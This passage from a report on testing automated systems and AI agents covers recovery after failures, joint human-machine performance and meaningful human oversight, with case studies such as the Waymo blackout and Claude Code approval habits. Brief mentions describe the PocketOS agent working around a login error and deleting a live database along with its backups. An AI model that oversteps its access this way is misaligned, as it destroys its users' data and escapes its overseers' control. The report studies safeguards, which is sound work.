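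Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a situation made up of familiar parts. The PocketOS agent dealt with an ordinary login error, token and command, and the mistake lay in what the command would delete. To catch such cases, engineers also have to monitor results, such as a correction that repeatedly has no effect or a sudden rise in requests for help.

### The San Francisco power cut

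Waymo had planned for broken traffic lights. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo (2026) explained the design to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. When a car's software has low confidence, it may send a remote worker a request to confirm that the car can proceed, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks when its fleet was small, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked in smaller outages.

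On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The timeline below combines Waymo's account with the city's, from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
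| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

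Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that were counted as needing outside help, though Waymo says some had other causes, such as congestion. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the others. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* both report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure appears to be the number of stops.

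The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is decent evidence that they can handle a dark junction. But that total includes crossings where the cars' confidence was high, so it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if cars with low confidence had gone ahead without sending a request.

Each car that stopped to send a request was working as Waymo had designed it to. The failure appeared only when many cars sent requests at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, although the rule that made a car wait indefinitely was also a software design choice. Disruption to the mobile network may have contributed, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage affected it too. Waymo's account mentions only the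 volume of requests. KQED reports that the company had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars nationwide.

The power cut was a recognised risk in San Francisco, a city that prepares for earthquakes, but it had not been modelled. There had also been a warning about Waymo's help line for first responders. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, the city's dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. During the power cut in December, they made 31 calls totalling more than two and a half hours, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

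### When stopping does harm

Whether a safe state limits harm depends on the circumstances, which for a car include what the cars around it are doing. One taxi waiting at a dark junction inconveniences the drivers behind it, but dozens can block ambulances and fire engines, which are needed more during a blackout. The city's fire department received 58% more calls than usual over the 24 hours. Besides the ambulance, stopped Waymo cars obstructed crews at two fires, and another blocked a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

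The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage, and that busy staff probably left many incidents out. These problems make the comparison rough, but they don't cast doubt on the ambulance delay.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, which stopped new rides but did not clear the streets. It then told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking out of the way is a much better safe state than waiting at a junction, but a car has to be able to get there. Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is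 difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Before accepting a safe state, a buyer should ask whether the system can reach it without the part that has failed, how long the system can stay there, who else that would put at risk, and what happens if every copy of the system enters it at once. Waiting for a remote answer does not work as a safe state in a blackout, because the blackout can cut the connection the system needs and leave every copy waiting at the same time.

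Always driving on would also be dangerous, because a car that crosses a junction while uncertain may hit someone. A company could reduce both risks by letting the car wait for a short, fixed time and then move to the kerb if the way is clear.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It would probably have helped in December, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The company says it also changed its emergency staffing, but at a hearing in March 2026 it would not tell the city's supervisors how many staff it had added or commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages.

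State rules now require some of this. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also electronically close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. These rules directly address the dispatcher's 53-minute call, but they help less when a car is stuck, and San Francisco's fire department says remote operators sometimes can't move a stuck car.

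San Francisco had gone further, asking companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test them with the city, both on paper and on the road. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman similarly argued that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake.

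In May, the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). A written description is much weaker evidence than an exercise. According to the same document, the commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled that road safety was a matter for the DMV. In September, Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed rules on permit exemptions, airports and other administrative matters, but emergency plans were not among the issues.

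Meanwhile, Waymo cars had again been involved in severe gridlock, this time during Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Marking a region as blacked out is a good way to handle a blackout, but it would do little about gridlock when the cause is a holiday crowd.

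### Four ways to test recovery

Engineers can test recovery by causing trouble on purpose and observing each of the six steps. They should normally do this in a copy of the system, with fake money or simulated streets.

| Method | For an invoice agent | For a taxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a fault | Make the bank's system accept a payment but never reply | Delay every answer from remote staff by five minutes |
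| Withhold the scenario | Have an outside tester change all account numbers at one bank | Have the fire service choose an emergency and reveal it on the day |
| Combine failures | Cut off the bank, the email system and the manager's phone | Turn off traffic lights, mobile service and power at the depot |
| Interrupt a task | Cancel the order after the agent has matched it but before it pays | Close a street while cars are already on it |

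Fault injection is the easiest method to automate. In the early 2010s, Netflix became known for Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shut down the company's own servers during working hours so that engineers had to build services that could survive the loss. For an AI agent, faults that produce no error message are usually more revealing, because the agent has to notice the problem itself. For example, a tool might return yesterday's data without warning.

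Withholding scenarios from developers prevents them from preparing for the test, but each scenario works only once. After a failure, the developers will fix that case, and a second run only tests the fix. The tester needs a new scenario that strains the system in the same way.

Testers can't try every combination of failures, since even twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Looking for faults with a common cause is more useful, because these are likely to occur together. In December, a single fire disabled traffic lights and cut power at Waymo's facilities. Rayo and colleagues also found that hidden connections between automated systems can make a supposed backup part of the same failure.

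Interruptions test whether the system can resume a task after the situation has changed. Woods recommends disrupting activities that are under way and then checking whether people and machines can resume them despite the lingering effects. After an interruption, an agent may pay for a cancelled order because it is still following its old plan, or repeat completed steps because it has started again from the beginning.

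Whatever the method, the tester should record how long the system took to notice the surprise, how much harm it did before it reached a safe state, and whether its report matches an independent log. If the tester records only whether the task succeeded in the end, an agent that paid an invoice twice and then got one payment refunded would pass.

### How well software agents recover

Researchers have begun to measure recovery in software agents. *PALADIN* (2025) made agents' tools fail, with timeouts, error messages and inconsistent results, and counted how often the agents recovered. An ordinary agent recovered in about 24% of cases. An existing method that makes a model criticise its own work reached 76%, and training on more than 50,000 examples of failure and recovery raised the rate to about 90%. The trained agent kept most of this ability with tools it had not seen before.

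Developers can therefore train an agent to recover, and an agent that has learned only from successful examples may lack this skill. But the researchers drew both their training examples and their tests from known types of tool failure. The 90% score covers only failures they had anticipated, and performance on a true surprise could be much lower.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 1,280 runs of tasks such as scheduling and booking travel. Rewording the requests reduced the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Of the faults the researchers injected, limits on how often the agent could call a tool did the most damage. When they combined rewording with faults, a simple agent held up better than one that also stopped to reflect on its mistakes, so extra reasoning does not guarantee better recovery.

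Agents also have to recover from their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented 14 open models with the same mistakes, either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier answer. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers, even though they could correct the same errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake eliminated most of these failures. These models had not been trained to reason at length, and models that had been trained to do so did much better, so current agents probably fail less often. Testers can still use the method by putting a false statement in an agent's notes from the previous day and seeing whether the agent checks it.

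### Backups the agent cannot reach

As a last resort, people can restore an earlier copy of the data (rollback). PocketOS lost this option because a single token gave its agent access to both the live database and the backups.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't change or delete it. The company should keep the backup in a separate account, with credentials stored where the agent can't read them. Many storage services can also lock a copy so that even an administrator can't delete it for a fixed period. A live duplicate of the database is not a substitute, because it will copy a deletion within seconds.

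The company also has to practise restoring the data. After one of its engineers deleted the live database in 2017, GitLab discovered that its regular backups had not been working. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier. A restoration drill would have exposed the problem and shown how long a recovery takes and how much recent work it loses.

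Rollback can't recall a payment or anything else that has left the system, so for those actions the company has to rely on the limits in the grant.

### Can anyone test for a surprise?

An obvious objection to these tests is that a surprise is something nobody anticipated, so it stops being a surprise once a tester writes it down. On this view, the tests only add to the list of situations the designers planned for, and the next disaster will come from a situation that isn't on the list.

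A withheld scenario can still test the response to surprise because it is new to the developers and the system, whose response matters, even though the tester knows it. Testers also don't need to foresee every cause, because many different causes put the same strain on a system. Asking what would happen if requests rose tenfold for an hour would have been enough to find the weakness in Waymo's help line, without imagining a fire at a substation. Blackouts, earthquakes and software faults could all produce such a rise, as could events nobody has thought of.

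Organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents already work this way, according to research that Dietterich draws on. They assume that there are failures they haven't seen yet. Their teams practise improvising with the people and procedures they have, and they treat a long period without near misses as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough.

The objection still has some force. Waymo's checks worked in small outages, but that didn't show how they would perform in a large one. A real surprise can also disable the means of recovery, as the blackout did when it cut power to Waymo's own facilities. A failed recovery test is therefore much more informative than a passed one. A fleet that can't clear a street in an exercise almost certainly can't do so in an earthquake. If the fleet can clear 50 cars in an hour, there is reason to let the company run 50 cars in that area,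 but little reason to assume that it could clear 800.

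## Testing whether people and the system work well together

Clearing stalled driverless taxis from a street takes dispatchers, firefighters, remote operators and the cars' own software. The group can fail even when each does its own job well, so a buyer needs a measure of joint performance, meaning how well they work as a unit, in addition to separate scores for the people and the software.

Much of the thinking on this subject goes back to *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), which starts from how people coordinate with each other. It describes a "Basic Compact", in which people who work together agree, usually without saying so, to put the shared goal ahead of some of their own short-term aims, correct misunderstandings when they notice them, and warn the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone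 to hospital might turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car will no longer behave predictably. The PocketOS agent gave no such warning before it tried to work around its login error.

### Ten challenges and three abilities

Eight of the ten challenges fall under three abilities.

| Ability | Challenges | What an invoice agent would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Showing status and intentions | Reveal its state and plans, read other people's signals, direct attention to what matters | Tell the clerk that it is holding 40 payments and why, and notice if she doesn't reply |
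| Being predictable | Behave consistently, and keep track of what others are doing and whether they are in trouble | Treat similar invoices alike, and expect the clerk to pay urgent bills by hand |
| Accepting redirection | Follow changed instructions, negotiate goals, treat every plan as provisional | Stop in mid-batch when a manager lowers the limit, and list the suppliers it will now pay late |

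The other two, keeping to the Basic Compact and limiting the effort that coordination takes, apply throughout. For example, an agent that sends a clerk 400 status messages a day shows its status, but the clerk will soon stop reading them.

Showing people a system's status matters most when the system is coping with trouble. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. When it can no longer compensate, the crew suddenly has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues object that these alarms tend to go off either too early and too often, or too late. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) adds that crews need information about the system's status even when the automation "performs as designed", because those flights can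 end badly too.

People can no longer predict a system when it changes mode without a command, gives no clear sign of the change, or behaves the same way in every mode except one. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists these among the common design flaws behind "mode confusion", a factor in many recent aviation incidents. Similarly, Klein and colleagues warn that the more an adaptable agent adjusts to its operator's habits, the harder it becomes for the operator to predict what it will do.

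"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" recommends that people redirect a system through limits they can change while it is running, without rewriting its code or needing its cooperation. This is still good advice. The paper also states that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact, an agreement to work together toward shared goals. That is now partly out of date, since a language-model agent can discuss goals and explain that it is stuck. A buyer has to test whether the agent does so when it matters.

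### Common ground

Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and need in order to understand each other's messages. It erodes when the situation changes and some people don't notice. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The display didn't show who had noticed the event, so the brigade commander had to call one staff member to check, which was an aide's job. Radio operators deal with the same problem by saying "roger" to confirm that they have received a message.

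Competent people can act on conflicting understandings of a situation if nobody checks for the conflict. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in Germany. The controller told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, while the cargo plane's system told its crew to descend. The controller couldn't see either advisory and repeated the instruction to descend. The passenger crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

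*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses the accident as a test case for monitoring software and notes that the deviation is "invisible in the transcript". It appears only when someone compares the cockpit advisory with the controller's instruction. The German investigators also found that the rules on collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance system if it conflicts with the controller. Those who give an AI system authority to act should likewise decide in advance whose instruction prevails when a person and the AI system disagree.

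### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

Rayo and colleagues found similar confusion over authority when they re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Their method, automation-centred process tracing, follows the automated systems through each event. They examined how the roles of crew and machines came to be mismatched with the situation, how the mismatch was resolved, and whether the automation helped or hindered.

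According to Woods's summary, automated systems could constrain, counteract or overrule a crew trying to fix a worsening situation. One system could also hide another's faulty behavior or incorrect setup. Safeguards that failed to warn the crew delayed diagnosis, while too many warnings could obscure the one that mattered. Crews were sometimes unsure who or what had authority over which functions, partly because the automation changed its configuration without clearly showing it. Faults could speed up events or occur in phases of flight that left little time to think. It was largely the crews who resolved these problems, by reconfiguring the automation.

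A Malaysia Airlines flight, not necessarily one of the eighteen, shows how several of these problems can combine. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth on autopilot when its displays indicated that it was close to both its minimum and maximum speed. The nose pitched up and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, losing speed until the stall warning went off. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, then added thrust, and the captain countered it by pulling the thrust levers back to idle. The aircraft pitched up again before the crew brought it under control and returned safely to Perth.

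The fault began in 2001, when an accelerometer failed in the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit had spares, so it stopped using the failed accelerometer and the airline didn't have to replace the unit. When a second accelerometer failed during the 2005 flight, a software error made the unit use the first one's false readings again and pass them to the flight controls. The unit's designers had never considered that sequence, so their tests didn't cover it. The spares had hidden the broken part from the crew, and once the false readings got through, the autothrottle worked against the captain's attempt to recover.

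Automated systems can also interfere with each other when no crew is involved. SiliconANGLE's *Well behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes a 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud service involving two independent programs, each working correctly. One program applied a new configuration and began deleting old ones. The other was running late and overwrote the new configuration with an old one, just as the cleanup deleted that old one. Testing either program alone would probably have missed this.

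Rayo and colleagues studied only flights on which something had gone wrong, so their work can't show how often automation causes or prevents trouble. It is most useful as a list of situations to stage in a test.

### The nurse experiment

Accident reports also can't show how the same people would have done without the automation. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, using a display of each patient's details, vital signs and lab results.

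The participants worked under four conditions. In the first, they had no AI help. In the second, an algorithm showed the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care as a solid red bar. In the third, the AI marked the data relevant to the patient's condition but gave no prediction. The fourth combined the prediction and the annotations. Participants then rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Morey and colleagues considered performance good when concern was high for emergency patients and low for the others.

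| What the AI showed | When the AI was most accurate | When the AI was most misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with or without annotations | 53% to 67% better than without AI | 96% to 120% worse than without AI |
| Annotations alone | Better, but by less | Worse, but by less |

The percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other patients when working without AI. If they normally rated emergencies three points higher than other cases, a 100% loss would be a three-point shift in the wrong direction, enough for them to rate an emergency like an ordinary case.

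Nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, when the algorithm gave them misleading predictions on cases they handled easily without AI. The algorithm found these cases difficult, so the two seemed to have complementary strengths and might have been expected to do better together than either did alone.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that most of the study's participants were undergraduates. Only twelve were licensed nurses, which is too few to say much about experienced staff. Nurses on a real ward can also walk over to the patient or ask a colleague, which might reduce the harm. But the effect is so large that a hospital can't safely assume its own staff would be unaffected.

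### How the average conceals the danger

Suppose the algorithm is accurate for 90% of patients and badly misleading for the other 10%. Using the middle of each range for predictions, the average change in performance is

0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108% ≈ +43%

A hospital that saw only this figure would buy the tool. By this measure, the tool's benefits would still offset its harms even if it badly misled nurses about 36% of patients.

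The average is misleading because slightly better judgements about many patients can offset a missed emergency. If 50 of 1,000 patients are heading for an emergency, a 10% error rate spread evenly would make about five of those emergencies look routine. Real errors are often milder than the worst ones in the experiment, so the true numbers would probably be less extreme. The hospital still needs a separate result for the cases the AI gets wrong.

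### Why explanations did not help

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Rayo said the bar "swept everything else away", and participants followed it even when the annotated data didn't support it. Follow-up analyses suggested that they didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and don't attribute the results to laziness or to nurses deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Nurses who saw no reason to doubt the prediction would have had little reason to check it against the data.

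Research on skin diagnosis is more mixed. DHInsights reports that explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when it was wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. People also relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied sonographers, call the role of explanations in clinical decisions "poorly understood", which seems fair. A buyer should therefore test explanations on the screen that staff will use.

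These results also cast some doubt on the high rate at which doctors in Utah agreed with Doctronic. The doctors saw the software's recommendation before they decided, so its influence may explain some of the agreement. The state could check this by having a sample of doctors decide before they see the recommendation.

### A test procedure for joint performance

Joint Activity Testing, a method by Morey, Rayo and Woods, measures how well people and the system perform together on a range of difficult cases. Testers include cases where the AI does well, moderately well and badly, and they report the results for each group separately.

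Before testing people and the system together, evaluators can check the design against rules of thumb, which takes less effort. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer fourteen such rules, which they revised after two rounds of trials with practitioners. One is to show data in context. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be low enough to set off a hospital alarm all night. If the screen shows the patient's usual rate next to the current one, a nurse can see that the alarm is irrelevant, even though the alarm system cannot. Rayo says that a technology that does well on such rules "probably still isn't quite ready", so the joint test is still necessary.

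For an invoice agent that prepares payments for clerks to approve, the tester could use cases like these:

| Type of case | What the agent does | What a careful clerk could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Flags an invoice with an unfamiliar bank account | The account differs from the one on file |
| Agent is slightly wrong | Approves a genuine invoice that charges for delivery twice | The total is a little high |
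| Agent is badly wrong | Marks a forged change of bank details as verified | Nobody phoned the supplier |

The cases where the system is badly wrong should include some that clerks find easy by themselves, because the nurse experiment suggests that a misleading system can do the most damage there. Such cases may be so rare in ordinary work that a random sample contains none, so the tester has to add them deliberately. But if every third invoice is suspicious, the clerks will be unusually alert, and the results will look better than they would in ordinary work. Putting many ordinary invoices between the suspicious ones reduces this problem.

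The tester then assigns clerks at random to work with or without the agent. Both groups handle the same cases, and no clerk sees a case twice. The tester also runs the agent alone on those cases to see whether the clerks improve on its results. If clerks by themselves stop 18 of 20 forged requests and clerks with the agent stop only 8, the agent has made the company more vulnerable to forgery, even if it saves time on other work.

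The company should time the clerks' work rather than rely on asking them whether the agent helped. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since and may no longer slow developers down, so the better reason to time the work is that the developers misjudged their own speed.

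In the second half of the test, the tester interrupts the work, as Woods recommends. Halfway through a batch, a clerk goes home, a manager halves the payment limit, and a supplier calls to say that someone has already paid by cheque. The tester watches who notices each change, whether they tell the others, and whether the agent follows the new limit straight away. Two parties may do the same job, or each may leave it to the other.

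The tester can also measure common ground directly by pausing the exercise and asking each person what the agent is doing, what it will do next and who can stop it. The tester then asks the agent the same questions about the people, and checks all the answers against an independent log. Aviation researchers have used pauses like this since the 1980s to test what pilots know about their situation. If the clerks can't predict the agent's next step, the display may need to show its upcoming actions. Woods proposes "what's next" diagrams for this, though so far they exist only as custom-made examples.

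The main objection to joint testing is that it is slow and takes expertise, as Morey and colleagues admit. A company has little reason to do it for software that only matches invoices to orders. But it doesn't always require hundreds of participants, and most of their laboratory's earlier projects used 20 to 30. If a test goes badly, they advise concentrating on helping people recognise and recover from the system's errors, including errors that no test has covered, rather than only correcting the cases that failed.

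### From advice to action

The nurses received advice, and a system that can act on its own may affect people differently. A misleading prediction did harm by influencing the nurse's judgement, but if an agent pays an invoice without approval, a wrong decision takes effect without influencing anyone's judgement first. The losses of 96% to 120% therefore don't apply to such decisions, where the agent's own error rate matters more.

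However, the nurses' failure to recognise wrong predictions probably does carry over, since someone still has to notice when an agent has gone wrong. That may be even harder for a person who hasn't worked through the case. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a model in which a failure causes an abrupt drop in people's performance if the degree of automation is above a certain threshold. The paper describes this threshold as vaguely defined, so a company can't look up where it lies for its own payments.

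On the other hand, actions can leave evidence that advice doesn't. The 777's captain could tell that something was wrong because the aircraft was climbing steeply. A supplier that hasn't been paid will complain. But this evidence can arrive too late to be useful. A company may not learn that a change of bank details was forged until it has sent the thief several payments.

Experience with software suggests that people often have to step in. Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 incident reports and analysed 189 that involved automation. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of those incidents. The figure for all faults is probably lower, because faults that the automation fixes by itself may go unreported.

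There is little direct evidence on people working alongside AI systems that act on their own. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found thirteen reports on systems that met its criteria for agentic AI. Only two evaluated the systems in live work with nurses, and none examined who is accountable after an AI-related error.

Results from an advisory phase can therefore help a company choose its test cases, but the company should repeat the joint test with the agent making the payments itself, in a copy of the system with fake money. In this version, the clerks must notice a wrong payment, stop any that follow and repair the damage. The tester records how much the agent has wrongly paid out by the time they notice, and compares the losses with those of clerks who do all the work themselves. If the agent and clerks together lose more to forged bank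 details than clerks alone, the company can leave changes to bank details to the clerks and still let the agent match invoices.

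## Checking that the human supervisor can intervene

A clerk who spots a forged payment must be able to stop it and any others waiting behind it. Naming her as the agent's supervisor is not enough, because she also needs information, time, skill and the power to stop an action. The company should hold her responsible only in proportion to that power. It can check all of this before it grants the agent authority.

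| What the supervisor needs | For a clerk who oversees an invoice agent | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The bank details on file and the source of any change | Ask her to verify a payment without the agent's summary |
| Time | Long enough to phone a supplier before the money leaves | Time a real check and compare it with the gap between requests |
| Skill | The ability to investigate and pay invoices by hand | Have her process a batch without the agent |
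| Power to stop | A control that blocks payments at the bank | Use it in mid-batch and count the payments that still go out |
| Proportionate responsibility | She answers for payments she could have checked and stopped | Compare her job description with the other four results |

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be properly responsible for what a weapon did by itself. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later set two conditions for such control. First, the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature. Second, at least one person who designs or works with the system must understand it, technically and morally, well enough that others can trace its effects back to that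 person.

These conditions are hard to build from directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned them into four properties, which would look like this for an invoice agent:

- The system has explicit moral limits as well as technical ones. The agent can delay every payment until the last legal day, but the company may decide that it should not do this to small suppliers.
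- People and the system have compatible pictures of the task and of each other. This fails if the clerk believes that the agent has verified a bank account, while the agent treats her approval as the verification.
- Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
- Every action links to a human decision. The person deciding knows at the time that they are responsible, and an investigator can later find out who decided what.

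The rule about responsibility, authority and ability is the easiest to check. A clerk who has to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day doesn't meet it, because she has 72 seconds for each and phoning a supplier might take ten minutes. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give a similar example, a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations.

The four properties came from structured discussion, with a partly automated car and a hiring tool as example scenarios. They are therefore a good checklist, but nobody has shown that systems with all four have fewer accidents.

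### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border work.

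The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties have not started yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably never count as high-risk, and the Act excludes military systems.

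Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which allows supervision from a distance. The article also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A company could install a stop button and teach its staff about automation bias without finding out whether anyone would press the button in time.

### Fading skills, drifting attention and late handovers

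In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a danger in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but they still have to step in when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than the routine work did. She also noted that even a motivated person can't watch attentively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens.

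Doctors may lose skills this way too. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain some of the decline. An organisation that plans to fall back on its staff should still measure how well they work without the system.

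People also pay less attention when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If supervisors of AI systems behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent improves.

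A handover can fail even if the supervisor is skilled and awake, because it takes time to work out what is going on. Uber's test car in Tempe gave its operator a fifth of a second to do so. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in 2017 that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. At 60 mph, a car travels almost 2,300 feet in 26 seconds. Designers therefore have to plan for the slow drivers, and for the fact that drivers may not yet understand the traffic when they take the wheel.

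Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate one of its new autonomous combat aircraft, describes a more successful intervention in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026). On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the software had to keep the aircraft inside a marked area, but it made an inappropriate turn. Search commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand. He knew what the aircraft was supposed to do, had a safe alternative ready and could consult an expert on call. He warns that combat missions will not have these controlled conditions.

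An operator with a stop button still has to judge when to use it, because search can also lead an agent to do something unexpected that turns out to be right. An operator who stops every surprise gives up the agent's main advantage over a simple autopilot. He wants the Air Force to give operators measured probabilities that the software will perform each task correctly, so that they don't have to rely on instinct. Simulators could supply some of these figures, but he cautions that training conditions may not match combat. Office supervisors face the same difficulty when an agent takes an odd but legitimate route to a result.

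### How approval becomes a habit

The best data on what supervisors of software agents actually do come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until recently asked users by default to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user message and the next.)

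Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but not every interruption is oversight. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start.

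Later figures are less reassuring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts were probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a failure. However, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely. Users did reject 39% of the plans the agent presented. They may often have done so because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger, but they had evidently read the plans.

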